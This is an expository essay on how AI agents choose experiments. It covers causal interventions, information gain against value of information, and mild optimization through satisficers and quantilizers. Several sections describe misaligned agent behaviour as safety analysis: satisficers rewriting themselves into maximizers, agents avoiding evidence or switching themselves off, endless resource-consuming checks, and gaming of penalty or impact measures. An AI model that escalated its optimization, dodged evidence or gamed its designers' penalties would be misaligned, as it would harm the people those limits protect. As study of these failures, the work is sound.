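# Active experimentation: how an agent's search for knowledge becomes action

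## Observing, experimenting and acting mildly

Active experimentation means acting on the world to learn about it. A gardener who notices that the beans by the wall grow taller is only observing, but she is experimenting if she waters two rows differently to compare them. Statisticians have a theory of how to choose experiments, and philosophers have a newer literature on what good inquiry requires. Both are relevant to the theory of artificial agents, where an agent is any system that chooses actions based on its beliefs and a goal.

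An agent can improve its beliefs by thinking harder about the data it already has, but it can answer some questions only by experimenting. An experiment here is an action that the agent chooses at least partly for what its outcome will reveal. Like any other action, it uses resources and has side effects. This is a problem when designers want an agent to act mildly, that is, to stop short of pursuing a goal as hard as it can. The agent may need to do something quite forceful just to find out what it needs to know.

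### What watching leaves open

Suppose half of a large group of patients takes a drug, and 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. Perhaps the drug raises every patient's probability of recovery from 40% to 80%, and chance determined who took it. Or perhaps the drug does nothing. Half the patients are robust and recover 80% of the time, the other half are frail and recover 40% of the time, and only the robust patients took the drug.

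Both stories predict the same records, but their predictions differ for a hospital that gives the drug to everyone. If the drug works, 80% would recover, whereas if it does nothing, 60% would, which is the average of 80 and 40, as before. A million more records would give more precise estimates of the 80 and the 40 but no evidence for one story over the other.

A hospital can tell the two stories apart by tossing a coin to decide whether each patient gets the drug. If the drug works, the recovery rates in the two arms of the trial are 80% and 40%. If it is useless, both are 60%, because the coin has spread robust and frail patients evenly between the arms. The coin toss is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside, whereas an observer waits to see what value the variable takes. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes this operation as removing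 every influence that normally determines the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do" for it. P(recovery | drug), the recovery rate among patients observed to take the drug, is 0.8 in both stories, but P(recovery | do(drug)), the rate when the drug is assigned, is 0.8 if the drug works and 0.6 if it is useless. A randomized trial estimates the second quantity directly, and, as *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains, it can sometimes be calculated from a causal model.

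The problem in the drug example is common. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, studied the hierarchy from observing to intervening to asking what would have happened otherwise. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes their result, observational data underdetermine the answers to questions about interventions for almost all causal models. For one family of models, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that the missing information grows with the square of the model's size, even with infinite observational data.

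With the right assumptions, a statistician can sometimes estimate the drug's effect without an experiment. If the records also listed each patient's prior health, and if some frail patients had taken the drug anyway, the statistician could compare patients who were equally healthy beforehand. But that works only if nothing else influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, which can't be confirmed from the records. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) make the general point in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed for conclusions about association. Researchers often have to rely on such assumptions because the decisive experiment may be too expensive or unethical.

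### Two ways to price an experiment

An agent that can afford only some experiments needs a way to rank them. One measure counts how far an experiment will shift the agent's beliefs. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin known to be two-headed has 0, and in general H = −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. Let θ be the unknown quantity, ξ the design of the experiment and y its outcome. The expected information gain is the average drop in entropy:

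$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\,\big]$$

The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces this criterion to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that θ can be almost anything the experimenter chooses, such as the location of a function's highest point or a set of future predictions.

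The other measure counts how much better the agent's later choice will be. Let a range over the actions open to the agent and let u be its utility, a number for how good each result is. The value of information is:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid y,\xi]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

The first term is what the agent can expect if it looks first and then picks its best action. The second is what it can expect if it picks now. Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) use a similar formula in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*. They criticize most recent methods for choosing experiments because those methods ignore the final decision. They trained a system to take that decision into account when choosing experiments, and it did significantly better on the decisions than methods that don't.

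The two measures can disagree widely. Learning how a fair coin landed yields one bit, but the bit is worth 0 if nothing the agent might do depends on the coin. Now suppose a safe option gives a reward of 6, and a risky one gives 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is worth 2 on average, so without a test the agent takes the safe one. A test that reveals the risky outcome in advance lets the agent take the 20 one time in ten and the 6 otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. The test yields only 0.47 bits but is worth 7.4 − 6 = 1.4.

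Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large, even when all the information concerns the right decision. In his construction, an agent must guess two hidden bits. For example, the first bit could be equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a penalty of 0.01 for a wrong guess, while the second is 1 with probability 0.1 and has a penalty of 1. Revealing the first bit gives 1 bit of information and reduces the expected penalty by 0.005, while revealing the second gives only 0.47 bits but reduces it by 0.1, twenty times as much. Reducing the first bit's penalty further makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

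An observation's value and its information gain coincide when the agent's final act is a probability forecast, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For other cases, Tuisov gives an upper bound. The value of an observation cannot exceed L√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss and I is the information gain in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For the risky option, the largest loss is 14, from taking the 6 when the 20 was there, so the bound is about 5.6, while the actual value is 1.4. The bound implies that an observation with almost no information gain cannot have much value, though a very informative one may still be worthless.

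Lindley intended his measure for experiments whose goal is knowledge rather than a decision, as quoted in *Active Inference with People* (2026). The value of information, by contrast, depends on who makes the decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) treats the case where one party designs the experiment and another acts on the result, by rules the designer may not fully know. If the person who receives the test result is so cautious that they take the safe 6 regardless, the test still yields 0.47 bits but has no value for the decision.

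The value given by the second formula never falls below zero, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. This result is conditional, because Tuisov limits his theory to internal computations, such as simulations and search steps, which affect only the final decision and the amount of computing used. A field trial has other effects, which remain even if the agent ignores the result.

### Inquiry that changes its own subject

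Both formulas also assume that the experiment gives information about θ without changing it. Philosophers have recently looked closely at what happens when it does change θ.

Norms of belief concern what a person ought to think, given the evidence. Norms of inquiry, which philosophers now call zetetic norms, also concern actions, such as whether to look in the pantry or run a trial. *Interventions in inquiry* (Carr, 2025) argues against zetetic veritism, the view that an act of inquiry is good to the extent that it makes the inquirer's later beliefs accurate. This view extends to inquiry what many epistemologists hold about belief, that accuracy is what makes beliefs good.

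In zetetic veritism, the penalty for an inquirer's degree of belief in a claim is the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. A belief of 0.7 in a truth gets a penalty of 0.09, and full belief gets none. The inquirer must choose an act that minimizes the expected sum of these penalties, over all the claims at issue, at some later time. The view is attractive because inquiry aims at answers and because one theory of value would serve for both belief and action.

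Carr asks the reader to imagine a biologist who finds an isolated miniature ecosystem, full of odd plants and fungi that will develop in unpredictable ways. She can watch it and remain unsure about much of it, or burn it to ash that will stay ash forever. Zetetic veritism requires her to burn it, because her beliefs about it will then be very accurate. In another case, an inquirer wants to know the chance that a ball drawn from an urn of white and blue balls will be blue. She could watch some draws, but by the veritist's standard she would do better to pour in blue dye.

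The obvious reply is that burning the ecosystem destroys the chance to learn how it would have developed, and perhaps to learn something about biology in general. Carr therefore adjusts the case so that most of the ecosystem was unobservable anyway and the biologist could learn the same laws from plenty of similar ones. The fire then seems less outrageous, but the view she criticizes implies that the biologist must light it, which remains very hard to believe. A veritist could still accept that conclusion. In the parallel debate about beliefs that make themselves true, some insist that it is irrational to turn down a true belief one could gain without losing anything.

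She argues that a person can come to have true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and that only discovery serves inquiry. She says the same argument applies if we replace accuracy with knowledge. She defines an intervention relative to a question, as an act that changes the chances of the possible answers compared with leaving things alone. Adding a new species to the ecosystem to see what it does is an intervention in Pearl's sense, but it need not change those chances, because the question is how the system responds to such a species, and that was settled before anyone added it.

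This suggests a replacement, "zetetic observationalism", which Carr sets out without endorsing. On this view, accuracy about a claim counts toward the value of an inquiry only if nothing the inquirer can do affects the claim's chance of being true. The inquirer can't affect what would follow from each available act, so accuracy about that still counts, and ordinary experiments still have value. Strangely, though, learning where a flock of birds will winter has no value of its own for an inquirer who could lure the flock to a sanctuary. Only learning where it would go if she lured it, and where it would go if she didn't, has such value. The rule also can't be applied to belief, since it would permit contradictory beliefs about anything within one's control.

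Lindley's formula correctly assigns zero bits of information gain to dyeing the balls blue, provided that θ is the original mix, because every draw then comes up blue whatever the mix was. This result relies on a modeling convention, which Rainforth and colleagues state in passing, that the starting beliefs about θ do not usually depend on the design of the experiment. If θ is instead the color of the next ball, and the agent is rewarded for how sure it ends up, dyeing the balls again scores highest.

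Philosophers also disagree about whether acts of inquiry form a distinct class. Carr doubts that they do, because everything anyone does yields some evidence. When she ate tacos, for example, she learned that the salsa had not gone bad. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) proposes that inquiry begins when someone intends to answer a question and acts on that intention. The definition of an experiment as an action chosen partly for what it will reveal makes much the same distinction, so it does not count simply eating tacos for lunch as an experiment.

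### Agents that stop short

A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. The worry is that the utility function someone writes down, or trains into a system, leaves out much of what people care about, and that hard optimization will exploit the omissions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes a fixed goal about outcomes provably brings about catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe. Rearranging the world to suit the wrong goal takes great competence, and a robot with random controls simply falls over. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount can both avert the catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes.

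Mild optimization is an attempt to find that middle ground through the agent's rule for choosing actions. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the standard example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild agent paints the car and stops, rather than covering galaxies with pink cars or spending vast resources on making sure the first one is really pink. Mildness differs from low impact, because an agent could go to extremes to minimize its impact.

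Capping the utility function does not produce mildness. If a pink car has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, a maximizer still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and there is always something more it could do to raise that chance. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95. This rule allows a mild plan but does not require one. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold, and so does a plan to build a maximizer and give it the job.

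A quantilizer closes some of that gap. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of ordinary actions with their probabilities, such as those a human might take in the agent's place. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a flaw in the utility function, scores highest, and does 1,000 units of harm, while the rest do none. Drawing straight from the base distribution causes 1 unit of harm on average. A maximizer picks the harmful plan every time and causes 1,000 units. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in a hundred and causes 10 units on average.

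Discarding the worst 90% of actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most ten, so expected harm rises at most tenfold. With q = 0.01, it rises at most a hundredfold. How safe a quantilizer is therefore depends on its base distribution, which also limits the experiments it can run. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions often have extreme results.

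### Where optimization can enter an inquiry

These definitions govern an agent's choice of action but apply less to the thinking that leads up to it. According to GreaterWrong, at many steps in a chain of thought, taking the top-ranked candidate is just as easy as taking a random good one. An inquiry has at least three such steps: choosing what to learn, searching for an experiment, and carrying it out.

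An agent asked to find a fertilizer for a tomato farm could try to learn which fertilizer is best, or only to find one that gives a decent crop. The first goal may require far more testing. In either case, the agent then has to choose an experiment. It could use the kind of field trial farmers already run, or it could score a million possible designs and pick the highest-scoring one, which may be very odd. Finally, it has to run the trial. Even with a modest question and an ordinary design, it could take over every field in the county to be sure of a clean result.

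The experimenter chooses what to learn by choosing θ before any calculation starts. Searching for the design with the highest score is a maximization, whether the score is information gain, as in a proposed AI system called Scientist AI, or the value of information, which contains a further maximization over the final action. Neither formula accounts for how the experiment is carried out, so unless someone adds a term for it, a trial that ruins the county's harvest scores the same as one that doesn't, if both produce the same data.

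A mild rule at the final step therefore does not guarantee that the earlier steps are mild. If the rule is extended to those steps, the agent may be unable to settle some questions, because no mild rule would select the experiments needed. How much does mildness limit what an agent can learn? When an agent chooses experiments for their relevance to its goal, does that bring back the strong optimization the mild rule was meant to prevent?

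## What a test is worth to a satisficer and a quantilizer

Suppose an agent can take a free test with no side effects before it has to act. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility never loses, in expectation, by taking the test. Satisficers and quantilizers don't meet one of the conditions of his theorem. With one proviso, a quantilizer still doesn't lose by taking the test, but a satisficer can end up worse off.

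### Good's theorem

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which takes only a few lines. An agent that acts without the test has to pick one action to cover every result the test might have had. An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result. Let g(a, y) be the probability of result y multiplied by the expected utility of action a given y. Looking first is worth the left side of this inequality, and acting at once is worth the right side:

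$$\sum_{y}\max_{a}\, g(a,y)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{y} g(a,y)$$

The left side adds up the best figure for each result, and no single action can give a higher total. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every result.

For a test with two possible results, the same argument can be shown on a graph of each action's expected utility against the probability of one result. Each action gives a straight line. A maximizer always takes the highest line, so its expected utility follows the upper edge of the lines. This edge is convex, which means it never rises above a straight line drawn between its two ends. The test moves the agent to one end or the other, so on average the agent gets the height of that straight line at its current probability. The value of the test is the gap between the straight line and the curve at that point, which is never negative.

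Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of Good's theorem in the 1920s but left it unpublished, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version in a neglected paper of 1931. Skyrms also extends the theorem from tests with clear-cut results to blurry observations and even to thinking alone, so long as the agent trusts its future beliefs. Trust here means that, on the supposition that it will later give a claim a probability of, say, 0.7, the agent gives that claim a probability of 0.7 now.

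Skyrms spells out what the proof assumes. The test must not change the world. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the result, which rules out a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees. Finally, the agent must expect to choose the best action afterwards, unlike Skyrms's example of a compulsive loser, who reads every result correctly and then picks the worst option.

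A further exception depends on the theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of having done them would be, so it recommends taking the opaque box alone. Suppose the predictor offers her a free look inside before she chooses, and is just as accurate about people who get this offer. If she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. An evidential decision theorist therefore turns down the look.

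Many Bayesians would say that the theorem has no real exceptions. The philosopher Wheeler describes it as lore that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning, and that once the agent has identified this cost, it only has to weigh it. This explanation works well for Costello, who used up a match to get his knowledge. It is less convincing for the compulsive loser, who loses because of what he does with the result. Satisficers and quantilizers resemble him in this one respect, since neither commits to choosing the best action after the test.

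### Refusing to know

Some agents turn down free information even though they always take the option they like most. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, traces this to violations of independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. If a person prefers B to A, independence requires her also to prefer "B if the die shows six, otherwise C" to "A if the die shows six, otherwise C", because the two gambles differ only when the die shows six.

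Many people break this rule. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn of 100, 89 of which pay nothing. The cautious bet pays $1 million on any of the other 11. The bold bet pays $5 million on ten of those and nothing on the eleventh. Someone may well prefer the bold bet, since a 10% chance seems close to an 11% chance and $5 million is much more than $1 million. But if she learned that the ball was one of the 11, she would switch to the cautious bet, which would then pay $1 million for certain. A friend offers to tell her, before she bets, whether the ball is one of the 11. She declines because she currently prefers the bold bet, and knowing the answer would lead her to take the cautious one whenever her choice matters.

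Wakker argues that anyone who violates independence will face some choice like this, and he counts that against violating it. One objection is that he assumes people stick to their plans, which more or less assumes independence. He replies that he assumes only that she will later choose what she then prefers, and that she can foresee this. If she could bind herself to the bold bet, the information would not harm her. He also rules out fear of bad news, dislike of responsibility and the effort of taking in the information, saying that these belong in the description of the outcomes. He admits that this can look circular, and accepts that the paper can be read as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

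Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* softens this result by showing that perfect information never hurts, even without independence, if the agent satisfies a weak dominance axiom. Roughly, this means the agent never prefers an option that does worse however things turn out. In the urn example, a friend who named the exact ball would let her collect $5 million on ten balls and $1 million on the eleventh, which is better than either bet. The harm came from a hint that only partly revealed the ball. A satisficer lacks even this protection, because it may knowingly take the worse of two acceptable options.

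### A free test for a quantilizer

The next two examples are illustrations rather than results from the literature. In the first, an agent has four actions, which are equally likely under its base distribution. Three of them yield 6, 4 and 0. The fourth is a gamble that yields 10 or 0 at even odds, for an average of 5. A free test reveals the gamble's outcome in advance.

| Agent | Without the test | If the gamble pays 10 | If the gamble pays 0 | Average with the test | Value of the test |
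|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 5.5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Agent that samples the base distribution | 3.75 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0 |

Without the test, the quantilizer picks evenly between the 6 and the gamble, its two best actions. If the test shows the gamble will yield 10, the quantilizer picks between the 10 and the 6. If the test shows the gamble will yield nothing, it picks between the 6 and the 4. The agent that samples the base distribution ignores utility, so it can't use what it learns.

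Mildness halves the value of this test, but it can raise the value of others. If the actions yield 10, 4 and 0, and the gamble yields 6 or 0, a maximizer takes the 10 regardless, so the test is worth nothing to it. The quantilizer averages 7 without the test. With the test, it averages 8 in the half of cases where the gamble yields 6 and replaces the 4, and 7 in the other half, for an overall average of 7.5. It gains because it sometimes takes its second-best action, and the test helps it identify which action that is.

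Good's theorem doesn't directly settle whether a free test could lower a quantilizer's expected utility, because the theorem assumes an agent that picks the best action, and a quantilizer often doesn't. But a quantilizer does maximize expected utility over a limited set of mixes, where a mix is a rule that picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. With q = 1/2, it uses the best mix that gives no action more than twice its base probability. In the example, no action may get more than a half, so the best mix gives a half to each of the top two.

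The graph then works as before, with a straight line for each mix, because a mix's expected utility is a weighted average of the lines for its actions. The quantilizer follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. The average value after the test therefore can't be lower than the value before it, so free information never hurts a quantilizer by its own measure.

The argument holds only if the same mixes are available before and after the test, so the base distribution has to stay fixed. If that distribution describes what a human operator would do, it may change, because the operator may act differently after seeing a test. Suppose an operator who has run the test waits for further results half the time, where waiting is the action worth 0, and takes each of the other three actions with probability 1/6. If the gamble will pay 10, the top half of the new distribution consists of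 the 10, the 6 and the 4, which average about 6.7. If the gamble will pay nothing, the top half consists of the 6, the 4 and some waiting, which average about 3.3. The quantilizer now expects 5 with the test, compared with 5.5 without it.

The quantilizer's utility function may also be wrong, which is the reason for making it mild. In the original example with four actions, suppose that the gamble's payoff of 10 comes from a flaw in the utility function and does 1 unit of harm that the function leaves out. Without the test, a maximizer never takes the gamble and does no harm. With the test, it takes the gamble whenever it will pay 10, and does half a unit of harm on average. The theorem remains true because the maximizer is better off according to its own utility function, but everyone else would have preferred that it not run the test. The quantilizer does a quarter of a unit of harm on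 average with or without the test. That is twice the harm of the base distribution, the most that q = 1/2 allows. This limit applies after each test result, so no test can raise the average above it.

### A free test for a satisficer

In the second example, the agent has two actions. The first yields 10 for certain. The second yields 6 or 2 at even odds, for an average of 4. The agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 5.5, and it picks among acceptable actions with equal probability. Without a test, only the first action is acceptable, so the agent takes it and gets 10.

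A free and perfectly accurate test now reveals the second action's utility. If it is 2, nothing changes and the agent gets 10. If it is 6, both actions are acceptable and the agent gets 8 on average. The agent's expected utility with the test is (10 + 8)/2 = 9, down from 10, because the test's only effect is to make a worse action acceptable.

The agent's expected utility is not convex in p, the probability that the second action pays 6. It stays at 10 until p reaches 0.875, where the second action becomes acceptable and expected utility drops to 7.75. It then climbs to 8 at p = 1. At p = 0.5, the straight line between the two ends is at 9 and the curve is at 10, so finding out what the second action pays before choosing would lower the agent's expected utility by 1.

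The satisficer will not refuse the test, however, because taking it is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 10, and both exceed 5.5. Unlike the woman with the urn, it has no objection to information that leaves it with less. By its own standard this seems to do it no harm, since it requires only 5.5. But a designer who chose 5.5 as a safety margin, and hoped for as much as possible above it, is worse off if the agent takes the test.

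The satisficer can avoid this loss by settling on a plan before the test and switching afterwards only if the plan has fallen below the threshold and another action meets it. Every switch then replaces something below 5.5 with something at or above it, so free information can't lower the agent's expected utility. In the example, the agent keeps the 10 whatever the test shows. The loss came from choosing afresh among acceptable actions after each piece of news, which the definition of a satisficer allows but doesn't require.

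### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

To decide whether a test is worth running, a satisficer has to predict what it will do with the result. This gives it a reason to change how it will later choose, which raises an older worry about satisficers. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that can rewrite its own code. A maximizer of some utility function brings about at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer has an acceptable strategy, it could also get an acceptable result by turning itself into a maximizer. Armstrong argues that this is easier when the strategy is complicated and rewriting is simple.

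This shows that the satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it wants to, since it is indifferent among acceptable plans, as several commenters on the post pointed out. One of them gave a stronger case. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so rewriting herself is the only plan that meets her threshold.

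The same thing can happen with an experiment in place of the coin toss. If the agent runs the experiment and then chooses like a satisficer, it may fall short of the threshold, whereas it would reach the threshold if it then chose like a maximizer. In that case, needing the information gives the agent a reason to optimize more strongly.

Sally could avoid the need to rewrite herself by choosing a whole strategy in advance, such as "turn down the first offer", and sticking to it. But no strategy can bring her more than 9, so in this game she acts exactly as a maximizer would. She is milder than a maximizer only in easier games, where several strategies reach the threshold and she may follow any of them.

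Another proposal in that discussion would require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on. The reply was that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it was satisfied. Suppose its threshold is 0.95 and it is 0.96 sure of success. An inspection would leave it either 0.99 sure or only 0.5 sure. If the agent trusts its future beliefs, these must average out to 0.96, so the chance of the bad result is about 6%. Inspecting could make the agent break its rule and not inspecting can't, so a requirement meant to keep the agent content gives it a reason to avoid evidence.

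The argument about rewriting applies less strongly to a quantilizer. As MIRI puts it, maximizing can be a very good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will seldom do it. A bound limits how often it does so, and the same bound applies to experiments.

### When the test is one of the actions

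So far the agent has received test results without running the tests itself. Usually an agent has to run its own tests, and a mild agent decides whether to do so by the same mild rule it uses for every other choice.

For a quantilizer, the limit follows directly from the definition in Taylor's 2015 paper. The base probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1 again. An action with base probability b therefore ends up with probability b/q if the agent keeps it whole, less if the cutoff falls in the middle of it, and 0 if the agent discards it. In every case:

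$$P(a)\le \frac{b(a)}{q}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)$$

Here c(a) ≥ 0 is the expected harm of action a. The second inequality is the familiar limit on harm, which is a factor of ten when q = 0.1.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 runs a trial with base probability b = 0.01 at most one time in ten, however much it could learn from the trial. A higher value of information can move the trial into the top tenth of the ranking, but moving it further up makes no difference. If the base distribution gives the trial zero probability, the quantilizer never runs it.

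In the example with payoffs of 6, 4, 0 and the gamble, the free test was worth 1 to the quantilizer. Suppose instead that running the test is a fifth action with base probability 0.01, and that the other four share the rest equally. The test is still free, and after it the agent quantilizes over the original four actions as before, so running it is worth 6.5, more than any other action. But with q = 1/2, the agent runs the test only 2% of the time. It takes the 6 with probability 0.495 and the untested gamble with probability 0.485. Its expected utility is 5.525, compared with 5.5 if there were no test. The test now adds only 0.025 instead of 1, because the agent has to select it and rarely does.

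If a designer lowered q to 0.01, the agent would run the test every time, because the test is its top-ranked action and fills the entire top hundredth of the base distribution. But the lower q would apply to everything the agent does, so the permitted harm would rise from twice to a hundred times that of the base distribution.

Ordinary experiments are less of a problem, because the cap applies to groups of actions as well as single ones. If people in the agent's place run some kind of field trial a fifth of the time, and any of these trials would answer the question, then b for the whole group is 0.2. With q = 0.1, the bound b/q is 2, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The quantilizer gives up knowledge that only unusual actions can provide.

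Another approach is to apply the mild rule only after the agent has explored. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states of the world. Its quantilizing agent first wanders at random until it has visited every state. Then it picks at random among the states whose observed reward reached a set level, and stays there. If only a small fraction of states have corrupted rewards, the agent loses little in the long run compared with the best possible behavior. When rewards are noisy, it has to revisit every state many times before it settles. The mild rule no longer limits learning, but the agent has to try everything first. This approach suits a world where the agent can visit any state and leave unharmed.

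### Whole plans or single steps

Many questions take more than one experiment. Suppose answering one requires three in a row, each with an independent base probability of 0.01, and let q = 0.1. The quantilizer could rank whole plans and draw one, or draw a new action at each step.

If the quantilizer draws whole plans, the sequence of three experiments has a base probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Dividing by q raises that to at most 1 in 100,000. If it draws step by step, each experiment has a probability of at most 0.1, so the probability of all three is at most 1 in 1,000. The last two columns below give the maximum expected harm as a multiple of the expected harm under the base distribution.

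| Experiments in a row | Chance, whole plans | Chance, step by step | Harm, whole plans | Harm, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If each experiment has probability b under the base distribution, a q-quantilizer runs n experiments with probability at most bⁿ/q when it quantilizes over whole plans, and at most (b/q)ⁿ when it quantilizes step by step. With q = 0.1, quantilizing step by step makes a long inquiry more likely by a factor of up to ten for each experiment after the first, and loosens the limit on harm by the same factor.

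The worst case is when the steps are dangerous only in combination. Suppose three experiments are harmless one by one but together do a million units of damage. The base distribution runs all three one time in a million, for an expected harm of 1. Drawing whole plans limits this to 10, but drawing step by step allows 1,000, because the tenfold increase compounds over the three steps. This is one way quantilizers can go wrong in repeated games. If each experiment instead does its own separate damage and doesn't change what the later ones will do, the harm from each step rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. A designer who was sure of this might quantilize step by step for the better odds of learning. It's hard to be sure with experiments, because people run them in sequence so that the results will add up to something that none of them shows alone.

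The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on treating the three experiments as independent, but a scientist who has run the first experiment of a series will usually go on to the second. If the base distribution starts such a series with probability 0.01 and continues it each time with probability 0.9, the whole plan has a base probability of 0.0081, and a quantilizer may choose it up to 8% of the time. So a quantilizer that draws whole plans can carry out a long investigation if people already carry out similar ones, but it will almost never carry out one that combines unusual steps in a sequence for the first time.

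### One pink car and endless checking

A quantilizer may experiment too little, while an agent with a bounded goal may experiment too much. For example, an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise is still a maximizer, so Good's theorem applies to it in full, and any free check that might lead it to act differently is worth making.

Suppose the agent has painted the car and is 0.999 sure that the job is done. A camera would catch nine out of ten of the remaining possible failures, such as a bad batch of paint or a fault in the agent's memory. If the camera finds nothing wrong, the agent's confidence rises to about 0.9999. The check is useful only because the agent can repaint the car if there is a problem. If it couldn't, the result would still raise or lower its confidence, but the average over possible results would remain 0.999.

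With repainting, the camera raises the chance of success by 0.0009. Another check that catches nine tenths of the remaining failures adds 0.00009, and the next adds 0.000009. All the checks the agent could ever make add at most 0.001 in total, but one more check always adds something. Armstrong mentions the same behavior in an agent with bounded utility that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

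In Good's theorem, a test is free if running it does not itself lower the agent's utility. The pink-car agent values electricity, metal and people's time only as a means to a pink car, so a check that uses up a city's power supply is free by this definition. In the extreme case described on GreaterWrong, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe if for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg, a very small amount of energy.

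A threshold of 0.95 lets the agent put down the brush at 0.999, but it also lets the agent build an observatory to watch the car forever. If the agent thinks of the observatory first, it can build it.

The natural reply is to penalize each check. Suppose each one subtracts 0.0001 from the agent's utility. The camera adds 0.0009, so the agent uses it. The next check would add only 0.00009, less than the penalty, so the agent stops. The penalty limits any sequence of checks. The agent can get 0.999 without running any of these checks, and no plan can give it more than 1 minus the total penalty. It will therefore never choose a plan with an expected total penalty above 0.001, or more than ten checks on average. If the penalty covers everything that people care about, it solves the problem of endless checking.

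Making the penalty cover everything is harder. A penalty for each check gives the agent a reason to make one enormous check instead of ten small ones. A penalty on time alone doesn't discourage the agent from using energy, and a penalty on energy alone doesn't discourage it from disturbing the neighbors. If the agent can build a helper that does the checking, the penalty has to include whatever the helper uses. The size of the penalty also has to suit the stakes. If the pink car were worth 1,000 units instead of 1, and the penalty were still 0.0001 per check, the agent could rationally accept up to 1 unit in penalties, or 10,000 checks on average.

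The agent also remains a maximizer, now of utility minus a penalty, so it has a reason to search for plans that score a low penalty under the designer's formula. Similarly, according to GreaterWrong, an agent that works hard to minimize its impact may break an impact measure that has even a subtle flaw. Telling a satisficer to pick the lowest-penalty plan among the plans above its threshold has the same drawback, because finding that plan is also a maximization. A penalty on checks therefore limits checking only as well as the designer's formula measures it.

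A quantilizer stops checking for a different reason, which is that extreme checks are rare in its base distribution, here the actions a person might take. A person who had just painted a car would look it over and perhaps come back when the paint was dry. If such a person would build an observatory to inspect it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would build one at most one time in 100,000, without anyone having to specify a penalty for building observatories. But this cap depends only on how rare an action is in the base distribution, so it limits a strange but valuable experiment as strictly as a strange and pointless check.

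## Bandit learners that settle for a good enough option

A quantilizer limits which experiments an agent is likely to run. A designer could instead leave every action open and have the agent learn to find a good enough action rather than the best one. Researchers have studied this idea most closely in a simple model of learning called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

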